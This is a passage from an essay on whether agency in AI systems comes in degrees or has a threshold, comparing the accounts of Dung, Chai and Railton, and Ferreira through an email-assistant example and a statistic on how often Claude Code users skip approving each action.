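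They want a sharp line mainly because people treat agents differently. They argue that we rely on machines but trust agents like ourselves, and that we should keep fail-safes in place for anything that only resembles one. But a cat is an agent on their account, and they still recommend keeping mugs away from a cat that likes pushing things off tables. People also extend freedom to AI systems gradually. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. This increase may reflect growing reliance rather than trust, but it doesn't look like a response to a categorical difference.

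Agency could still have a threshold even if everything leading up to it is gradual. An aeroplane's lift increases steadily with its speed, but at some point the plane leaves the ground. If agency is like this, a system should start to behave quite differently once its history, repertoire and goals influence one another strongly enough. Researchers could test this by giving otherwise identical email systems access to a day, a month or a year of their own history. A sudden rather than steady change in how they form new aims would favour a threshold over degrees.

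### What makes these dimensions of agency

A profile may not avoid the question, because without an account of agency there is no obvious way to decide which dimensions to include. A system's speed and vocabulary size also vary by degrees, but neither is a dimension of agency. The disagreement between the existing lists adds to this worry.

Dung answers that the other four dimensions describe how a system pursues its goals. He also defends the list as useful, but leaves open whether it is useful because it captures what agency really is. Chai and Railton make the more ambitious claim that their seven capacities form a *functional kind*, meaning that the capacities work together to let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change.

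The email system shows how the listed features depend on one another. Without a representation of the calendar, it would have a goal but no way to find the invitees. Without expectations, it could not recognize a bounced email as unexpected or learn from it, so it might keep using the same dead address. A large vocabulary is also useful, but a system can pursue goals without one. Dependence is therefore a better basis for the list than usefulness alone, because it gives a principled reason to leave vocabulary off.

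Accounts differ on how many of the parts of agency a system needs. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny some claim to agency to a sponge larva that can't plan but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Ferreira is stricter and requires at least a partial form of five elements: standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal of what is significant in it, selection within constraints, and revision after feedback. On Ferreira's account, a system that lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is. Ferreira calls this minimum "a floor, not a score", and allows for degrees of agency above it.

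Dung's view also sets a minimum, since nothing without minimal goal-directedness is an agent. The two views therefore differ mainly in where they set that minimum. By Dung's standard, a thermostat just qualifies as an agent if its goal helps anyone predict its behavior. Ferreira would presumably say it isn't one, because it doesn't appraise what is significant in its situation. Dung and Ferreira could still agree on every score in the thermostat's row.
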